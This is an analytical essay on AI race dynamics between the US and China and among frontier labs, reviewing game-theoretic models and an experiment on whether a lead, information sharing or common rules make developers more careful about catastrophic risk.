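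The problem is worst if the West puts all its efforts into one project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Like a common rule, a single project would let the US use its whole national lead for safety, but it would leave no second American developer able to match the system or notice that something was wrong. Several companies at a similar level can check one another, though they also push one another to hurry. A single project therefore makes a lead easiest to use for safety, but it also concentrates power most. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme centralisation would make a project easier to destroy in a single attack.

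The argument shares the hawks' premise that AI will be powerful enough to dominate others, so people who doubt that premise might dismiss both the argument and the hawks' case. But seizing power at home probably takes less powerful AI than defeating China. Plotters inside a government or a leading company already hold some of the power they need, and nuclear weapons don't protect a government from its own officials. So someone could think that China's nuclear deterrent would survive any American AI and still fear an AI-enabled coup in Washington.

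A better reply is that the same danger exists in Beijing, where fewer institutions could resist it. If one of the two countries is going to have such a system, courts and elections are a reason to prefer the US, even if they might fail. This answers anyone who would let China go first, but not Katzke and Futerman, who want neither country to build the system and think both could agree not to.

Some safety measures make the concentration of power worse. A company that delays releasing its strongest model keeps it from criminals, but also becomes the only party that can use it. Anthropic accepted this drawback in November when it stopped general releases of new frontier models. Rules that restrict a company's own use, such as the AI Futures Project's nine-month wait before AI can do AI research, have less of this drawback. Embedded evaluators would also help by letting outsiders see what a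 company does with systems that nobody else has.

### How much of the lead caution would cost

Even if the lead matters a great deal, it may be possible to be careful without losing it. Alexander estimates the cost of the safety laws that campaigners were promoting before the pacing proposals: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. Broadly, these would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, protect whistleblowers and report dangerous results.

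He starts from the budgets of two organisations that already run such tests, METR (about $5 million a year, by his estimate) and Apollo Research (about $15 million). He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train a next-generation model. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise that share to about 1%. Outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects campaigners to ask for next, might add another 1%. The combined 2% would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

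Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, the rules would set the US back three to six days. He compares this with selling advanced chips to China, which could cut the advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would reduce the lead to roughly four to seven months.

Alexander's estimates are rough, but the comparison would hold even if they were off by a factor of ten. They don't apply to pacing, though. A quota that left companies 5% of their compute for making models more capable would be a different kind of burden from a 1% testing cost. Alexander grants that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially may come one day, and he thinks worries about China would then be relevant, especially if China had solved its chip shortage. Someone can accept his figures for testing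 and reporting and still believe that a slowdown has to fit within the lead.

Alexander also suspects that modest rules could lengthen the lead. Security requirements that contain an AI system also keep out spies, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Rules might also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher restrictions. The attack on Hugging Face gives this some support. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, longer than Alexander's rules would have delayed the whole country. But SB 53 was already law by then, and it didn't prevent the attack.

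## Does a larger lead make developers more careful?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect a developer with a comfortable lead to use some of it to work on safety, while Katzke and Futerman expect a long lead to alarm the rival. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races that are relevant to both expectations. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains one of the earliest such models about AI.

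### A race in which safety costs speed

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds its AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

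A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much the team dislikes a rival's victory. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a developer who is 0.1 behind can catch up by giving up a tenth of full safety. If full precautions took a year, a lead of 0.1 would be about five weeks.

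Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by *d*, and the leader has chosen safety *s*.

1. To win, the laggard must choose a safety level below *s* − *d*. It has no reason to go much lower, so its chance of success would be about *s* − *d*, and so would its payoff.
2. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the laggard's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
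3. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

No rival will undercut a leader that keeps its safety at or below *d*/*e*. The leader wants its own AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level it can, which is *d*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. If it chose 0.3, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which is worth more to it than the 0.15 it would get by losing. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose full safety and still win.

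| Lead | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but the laggard's dread of losing, *e* in the formula, matters as much as the lead. If a policy doubles both, the leader's safety stays the same.

Amodei's rule that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead corresponds to the last column, where the rival considers losing as bad as a disaster. Against a less hostile rival, the leader can spend more than its lead on safety, because the laggard would have to run a serious risk of disaster to overtake it. This only works if the laggard believes in the danger. If it thinks precautions are pointless, it will drop them all, and then the leader can't spend more than its lead on safety, even if the laggard isn't very hostile.

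Both teams would gain if the laggard could bind itself to drop out. In the example with a lead of 0.1 and *e* = 0.5, the leader would then choose full safety. Its payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the laggard's from 0.1 to 0.5. This is a fair argument for promises like the one in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful project that is close to success. But the promise has to be binding, because once the leader had chosen full safety, a laggard that broke its promise could win with safety of almost 0.9.

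In this model, only the gap between the top two teams affects how careful the leader is, and adding teams tends to shrink that gap. When capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Anthropic's lead of many months over Chinese labs would do little to make it more careful if OpenAI were a few weeks behind.

### Knowing who is ahead

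The calculation above assumes that both teams know how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know neither their own nor their rival's. They conclude, surprisingly, that information makes the race more dangerous. It is safest when neither team knows anything about capability and each has to set its precautions for an average situation.

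The detailed results are more mixed. When two teams know only their own capabilities, each chooses safety *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5, a team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.6, whatever its rival's capability. It would raise its safety to 1 if it learned that its rival's capability was 0.3, and cut it to 0.1 if it learned that its rival's was 0.85.

A lead makes a developer more careful only if the developer knows it is ahead. The overall effect of this information depends on how often teams turn out to be close in capability. In the formulas, it also depends on *µ*, the top of the range of possible capabilities. When *µ* is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners helps little.

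| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The percentages are the chance of disaster. Ignorance is never more dangerous than the other two cases, but it is the least realistic one for companies that test their models every week. Of the other two, sharing information is safer in the first row and more dangerous in the last.

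In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The chance of winning rises with a state's advantage, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how steeply. For an advantage of 0.1, the leader's chance is 52% when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. In this model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage is then worth cutting corners for. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, because states that discover a wide gap compete less, and this outweighs the extra recklessness of states that discover they are close.

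The atomic bomb is an example of the harm that overestimating a rival can do. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

This matters for Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would learn how far along each company is. If American labs are only a few weeks apart, publishing the gap could make each of them hurry. But evaluators can also check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, an important factor the models leave out. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that secrecy can also tempt a company to break an agreement, since hidden progress lets it build a larger lead before its rival responds.

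### Whether a leader relaxes or pushes on

Economists have studied a related question since the late 1970s using models of patent races, in which firms compete to invent something and the winner gets the patent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points to models in which a large gap discourages the firm that is behind, so it spends less or drops out, and the leader can then choose its own pace.

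Other models emphasize pre-emption, where firms move early to secure an advantage before anyone else can, according to a summary in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Competition can speed up innovation in some conditions and slow it down in others, so economists have no general rule that leaders relax.

The two ideas are compatible if the leader relaxes only after the laggard has given up. Until then, a little more effort by the leader may persuade the laggard to quit, and a little more by the laggard may keep it in the race. Stafford and colleagues expect effort and corner-cutting to be greatest around the point where the laggard gives up, though they leave the question for future work. If they are right, a plan to extend a lead from six months to two years before slowing down could pass through the most dangerous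 stage of the race.

Patent races are also a limited guide to safety. In much of the literature on them, the loss to society is the money that losing firms wasted on research, rather than harm to people. A firm with no close rival has less reason to hurry, but it might use the time to cut costs or raise prices. Whether it spends the time on safety depends on what its managers, investors and regulators want.

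The companies' behaviour in 2026 is consistent with either view. Anthropic postponed a model while it led the Artificial Analysis index, as a leader under less pressure might, but OpenAI's pauses came when it had no clear lead.

### When the laggard gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the leader's AI can cause a disaster. The leader becomes less careful because the laggard threatens to cut corners. Stafford and colleagues instead model two states competing to be the first to deploy a powerful technology, and either state can cause a disaster that harms both.

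As the states learn about the technology, they can reach three levels of knowledge. At the highest level, a state can use the technology safely and is sure to succeed if it gets the chance. Below that, it chooses between waiting, deploying the most capable version it can build, and deploying a weaker version that it understands better. The stronger version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. Losing the race harms a state by an amount *e*, called its enmity, which is always less than the harm from a disaster.

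The laggard starts at the first level and the leader at the second, so the laggard can only deploy something it barely understands. In one illustration, each attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster, but if the laggard caught up first, it could deploy an equally capable version with a 1% risk. If the laggard dislikes losing enough and its crude version has a decent chance of working, it won't wait to catch up. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up.

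The result reverses when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak to win. The laggard then doesn't deploy its technology, and the risk rises if it catches up, because both states would have something worth deploying. When enmity is low enough, neither state deploys anything until it is safe.

Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have a chance of winning honestly, so they may not risk cheating. Those far behind give up, while those in between can win only by cheating.

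On this account, a growing lead between hostile rivals can raise the danger as the laggard loses its chance to win honestly, and lower it only once the laggard is so far behind that even cheating wouldn't help. The leader may also become less careful. If it expects the laggard to gamble, it has a reason to deploy early and end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Aschenbrenner expected a long lead to have the opposite effect.

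A third competitor complicates this pattern but doesn't overturn it. One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor. A three-way tie is safest when enmity and the quality of that technology are both high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Two American companies tied ahead of a Chinese company could therefore be safer than one American company far ahead of everyone, though only under particular conditions.

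The model also gives a reason for caution about Rendall and colleagues' suggestion that a leader should share its solutions to alignment. Making a technology somewhat safer can persuade a state to use it when it would otherwise have waited. In one example with low enmity, both states hold back while one is ahead if the strongest version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both deploy it whenever they can if the risk is below about 17%. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall. Between bitter enemies, who would deploy anyway, the same advance would help. Sharing a partial fix therefore needs more care than sharing a complete one, which would be worthwhile in either case.

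The weight this model deserves depends on whether the loser of a race can do serious damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the loser's precautions matter a good deal, since a company can evidently harm others without winning. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), when a disaster at any lab harms all of them, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

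### Testing the idea on people

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment on how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

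The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

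The game descends from one in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). *To regulate or not* simulated populations of developers that copy whatever strategy earns most. When the prize is close and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off if all play safe once the risk of a setback passes 33%, but unsafe play keeps spreading until the risk passes about 78%. By that reasoning, groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% should differ clearly.

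Fernández Domingos and Han found almost no difference between the two groups they had registered in advance to compare. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and the difference was 0.03 standard deviations. They added the 10% group later, when the first results did not match their model. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the others. (One caption in the paper reverses this result.) Players' attitudes to risk, measured by which of six coin-flip gambles they preferred, didn't predict their choices.

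The results about rivals and race position come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing these failures. The best-supported result is that players tended to imitate their opponents. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were further ahead were slightly *more* likely to choose Unsafe, though this could be chance. The expected pattern appears only when the analysis lets the effect of position vary with what both players did in the previous round. If both had played Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. If the player had just chosen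 Unsafe, each extra step of lead instead raised the estimated odds by about a fifth.

Cautious players who were ahead may have become more cautious, while reckless ones carried on as before. The data can't separate the effect of a lead from the kind of person who gets one, because leads weren't assigned at random. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents, and winners chose it more often than losers.

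The rules also gave laggards a reason to be reckless that real laggards lack. A player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the higher payment each round. A leading player had a lot to lose from a setback and needed only half a step to win. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their result as evidence of a fear of falling behind, but players who were simply maximizing their payments would have behaved the same way.

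Other evidence supports the idea more strongly than this experiment does. In the contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. Those results also depended on the details of the rules.

None of this measures how an AI company or a government would behave. The players were anonymous strangers competing for a few pounds, almost half of them from South Africa, in a task lasting about twenty minutes. AI companies have boards, regulators, staff who can resign and reputations to protect. The players could not negotiate a slowdown or inspect each other's work. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test how people behave when their carelessness might kill strangers. The results do suggest a prediction worth testing, that companies respond more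 to what a rival has just done than to how dangerous the technology is.

AI systems are no substitute for human subjects here. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind, and a model could remember the rules well and still lose track of the score.

### Whether the risk falls or moves

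A larger lead probably lowers the leader's own risk if the leader knows about the lead, cares about safety and doesn't expect the laggard to gamble. Total risk also falls if the laggard gives up or if its mistakes can't do much harm. Otherwise, some of the risk moves to the laggard, and the total can rise.

For the US and China, the answer depends largely on whether Chinese developers are in the dangerous middle range. They are behind, but their models are good enough to be useful in war and hacking. If Beijing sees American dominance as a disaster, it also has a motive to take risks. Scott Alexander attributes to China a strategy of making up for weaker models by deploying them sooner. This resembles the laggard's gamble in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, but it may be ordinary industrial policy. Anthropic's figures on the scarcity of published safety tests in China are consistent with a laggard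 being careless, but differences in regulation and resources could explain them equally well.

The lead Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would make the gamble less attractive only if China concluded that its weaker systems couldn't win anything that mattered. The length of the lead in months is a poor guide to whether China would conclude that. A competitor two years behind a rival with superintelligence might still have systems capable of causing a catastrophe, and it might also have become more desperate. A government that has given up on building the best AI could still deploy its weaker systems recklessly in a crisis.

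Lowering enmity reduces risk more dependably than lengthening a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it always makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues find that it never makes the race more dangerous, whichever side is ahead and by however much. They suggest that institutions to build trust may do more good than trying to widen or narrow the gap. Tighter chip controls can add to the American lead but also raise enmity, by giving Beijing more reason to fear what the US would do with that lead.

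## When competing developers would slow down

Even rivals who distrust each other have a selfish reason to want the whole field to go slower if a disaster at one lab would ruin every lab. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

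Three models published in 2026 help work out when competitors would slow down anyway. In all three, a catastrophe harms the rival as well as whoever caused it.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full-speed development. The firms face no risk of disaster while both are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

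Whether a firm slows down depends on how the risk compares with the profit it would lose by slowing, and it loses less if its rival slows down too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year at full speed raises a firm's future profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that the risk rises at half of full speed and is constant above that.

- If both firms slow to the threshold's pace, each loses half of its 20% gain but is spared half of the 10% loss. A year of pacing costs each about 5% of its future profits.
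- If one firm slows alone, it loses half of its 20% gain and its rival does it as much harm as before. The year costs it about 10%.

These two costs are the dividing lines in the main result.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Over 10% | Pace, unless safety has fallen too far behind |

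In general, the lower line is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If faster safety research raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.9, the lower line in the example would fall from 5% to 1% and the upper one from 10% to 2%.

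In the middle band, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up. The leader gains if the rival then slows too, but if the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed.

In the cooperative outcome, though, the leader loses its lead. The laggard runs at full speed until it catches up, and only then do the two firms slow down together. Amodei's plan protects the leader's advantage, so it gives the laggard less reason to join.

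Both firms also prefer to race instead of pacing themselves if the technology is already far past the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and bearing too much risk in the meantime. With the round numbers above, a 7% risk and a 15% discount rate (how much less a firm values profits a year away), two evenly matched firms would wait at most about 20 months.

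The result depends most on the firms sharing one estimate of the danger. A rival that estimates the yearly risk at 2% will race whatever the leader does, so under the model, a leader that estimates it at 8% should race too. The firms in the model also care only about their own profits. If they counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, they would be more willing to slow down.

The game in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment has a similar middle band. If players had to choose Safe every time or Unsafe every time, Unsafe would be the only stable choice when the maximum chance of a setback was below about 51%, and Safe the only one above about 92%. In between, either could be stable. The two groups the researchers set out to compare faced maximum chances of 60% and 90%, both within this band, which may partly explain why they behaved so alike.

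### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh study the effect of models that labs use only internally by adding a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible. Suppose the delay is six months and two firms have been developing AI at half speed. If one secretly switches to full speed, it will be three months of full-speed progress ahead by the time its rival notices. Both firms then race, so it keeps that lead.

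An arrangement can survive a longer delay when the risk is higher. With the round numbers, firms can sustain pacing at a 5.5% yearly risk only if the delay is shorter than about a year. At 7% they could tolerate a delay of almost five years, and above 10% a delay of any length. Below 5% they would not pace even if they could see everything immediately. So a lag of a few months matters mainly when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. The two economists suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the lag.

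This looks like the opposite of the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team sets its precautions once, so learning a rival's capability only helps it judge how far it needs to cut them. Here the firms keep choosing, so each can use what it learns to reward restraint or punish a breach. An evaluator who confirmed that every lab was keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing how far apart they were, might get much of the benefit of sharing information and avoid some of the harm.

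*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can't restart development once they stop. If firms immediately see when a rival stops, each can stop knowing that the other will follow, and the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out slowly enough, racing forever can become self-fulfilling. But when firms find out quickly, each also loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" because they find that, when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first destroy the outcome in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is very fast.

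### When the leader pauses and the laggard sprints

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two states competing to build superintelligence. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, or at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

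Each state chooses once, either to pause or to race. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built. Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, combines compute, research progress and economic size. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where coming second costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
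- The cost of losing control, *C*, compares that disaster with a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, measures how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a given gap says less about who will win.

A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if anyone loses control. If one state races while the other pauses, the effect on the odds is the same as shifting the gap by 0.15 in the racer's favour.

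There are four possible outcomes. In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust they could settle on either, as in the middle band of the two-firm model. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. With a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty (*W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, as in the preprint's first chart), the formulas give these ranges for *C*:

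| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

Subversion appears only when the gap is larger than about 0.13. A leader that far ahead can take precautions and still probably win, while the laggard gives up little by gambling because it will probably lose anyway. A wider gap therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

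The most direct way out of Subversion is for the laggard to fear losing control more. At a gap of 0.2, it stops sprinting once it regards losing control as 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Lowering the stakes also works. If *W* falls to 0.7, because the laggard expects to share some of the benefits or doesn't expect the winner to dominate it, the figure drops to 2.2. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 1.6. Closing the gap is riskier. For states with *C* = 2, shrinking it from 0.2 to 0.1 ends Subversion, but only because the leader starts racing too.

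In an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, the policy writer Aditya Sinha calls Amodei's September essay "a Subversion document", because Amodei assumes that China won't stop and calls for export controls to shut it out. Sinha argues that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to think a catastrophe would be worse, not when its supply of chips falls. The formulas support this. He adds that when Trump and Bessent describe defeat as total, they set the winner's advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. But under the formulas, export controls help more than he allows, because a wider lead makes the laggard's sprint less likely to succeed, even though it doesn't persuade the laggard to stop. At a gap of 0.2, a sprinting laggard beats a paused leader 38% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 5.7%. At a gap of 0.3, it wins 18% of the time, and the chance of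 catastrophe is 2.7%.

That reassuring result depends on the assumption that the race ends when someone wins, which the group lists as a limitation. If the loser carried on and built its own superintelligence, its carelessness would still matter. Pausing also has few drawbacks in the model. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, nothing goes wrong. Pausing in this sense is closer to building superintelligence with perfect precautions than to a moratorium. If pausing left some danger or delayed the benefits for everyone, the states would pause only at a higher *C*.

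The group argues that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cites the open letters of 2023, American opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several countries set up. Apart from a declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, little of this evidence bears on what Chinese leaders think, even though the laggard's fear is what would end Subversion. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the preprint, the group says only that the argument shows a pause *can* be in a state's interest. They think current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect to gain more from racing.

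### Three labs and one shared disaster

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates dates and probabilities for the race between companies. He models three labs during a *takeoff*, the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The labs start out equally advanced, and each picks a fixed share of its compute for capabilities research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

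A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the future value of all of them. If they all go equally fast, each creates a third of the danger. The labs also compete for a commercial prize that only one can win, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals that tie wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together. Going slower helps because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime, and in the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

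A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger, measured as a reduction in the monthly risks added up over the whole takeoff. For a racing lab, the reduction has to be 8.3 percentage points, which has three parts:

- 0.25 points because profits that arrive later are worth less.
- 0.5 points because a lab counts only a third of the danger that it creates.
- 7.5 points because delay lowers its odds of winning the prize.

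If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the first 0.25 points are enough to justify a month's delay. The rule affects all labs equally, so none loses ground to the others, and it accounts for all of the danger.

| | Compute for capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
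| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The rule that gives a 69-month takeoff is nearly a pause. The takeoff would last many decades if the labs' total compute didn't double every six months. The last row is closer to what the US could do alone, since the AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing could gain at most a year or so. On Gan's numbers, a rule that binds every American lab would still leave an almost 50% chance of catastrophe if Chinese competition limited the delay to a year.

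### One lab holding back

Gan then has one lab restrain itself while the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained lab's share for capabilities | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Same share for all three labs | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The restrained lab can remove only its own third of the danger. If its rivals didn't react, that would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 61%. But they also slow somewhat, from 50% to 35%, because each now has a better chance at the prize and so more to lose in a disaster. Their slowing lowers the chance of catastrophe by another four points.

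By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. Under the common rule, every lab's expected payoff would more than triple. Each lab would therefore vote for the rule but would not restrain itself first without it.

In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab has without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that. The ratio in his baseline is exactly three, so he can't say whether real labs would slow down or speed up.

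Rules that don't limit speed do little better in this model, so Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord to help. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they spend on capabilities to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. He finds that publishing all capability research immediately and in full would remove the reason to race, since no lab could get ahead, but it would also give the results to foreign rivals.

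### How far to trust the 18 and 69 months

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capabilities, and sets how strongly the prize attracts them to match that assumption. Only the common rule's 69 months are calculated, and they depend on the same guesses. Changing the guesses one at a time shows roughly how much.

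| Change | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months, 75% | 69 months, 6% |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% | 18 months, 25% | About 48 months, 4% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 36 months, 75% | 84 months, 4% |
| Two labs | 28 months, 53% | 69 months, 6% |
| Four labs | 15 months, 81% | 69 months, 6% |
| A head start matters half as much | 29 months, 49% | 69 months, 6% |

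The table's percentages are again the chance of catastrophe. In every row, development is much slower and safer under the common rule than in the race. The share of this difference due to the commercial prize is less certain because it depends on the order in which the changes are made. In the baseline, removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk, but removing it after making each lab count all the danger it creates closes 39%. At the lower danger level, the figures are 69% and 20%.

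In the model, no prize is strong enough to make labs choose to spend half their compute on capabilities if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though Gan points out that an estimate for a very fast takeoff should be higher than a general one.

The results depend most on the assumption that time makes AI safer. Gan sets the speed of safety learning to match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation would cut the danger from 75% to 40%. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only add months of exposure, and labs wouldn't slow at all, whether they were racing or following the common rule. So the figures can't persuade someone who doubts that safety researchers will use the time well.

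### What a leader can achieve alone

The benefit of slowing alone depends on whose AI creates the danger. In the two-firm model, only the most advanced firm's AI is dangerous, so a leader that drops to a safe pace removes all of the risk until its rival catches up. If the leader is six months ahead and the safe pace is half speed, the rival catches up in a year. In Gan's model, each lab creates its own share of the danger. A lab can hold back alone for as long as it likes, but this achieves less than a third of the possible benefit. Gan's labs start level, though, so none of them is a leader. A lab whose systems were much more dangerous than its rivals' would achieve more by holding back.

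American companies are a few weeks or months apart, so Gan's level start fits them better. A single company in that position loses a lot by slowing down and gains little safety, which supports Amodei's view that companies need a common rule, or at least an agreement. But slowing down might still be worthwhile as a way to invite rivals to do the same. In the middle band of the two-firm model, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and a company that slows visibly, with outsiders to confirm it, gives its rival some reason to expect cooperation.

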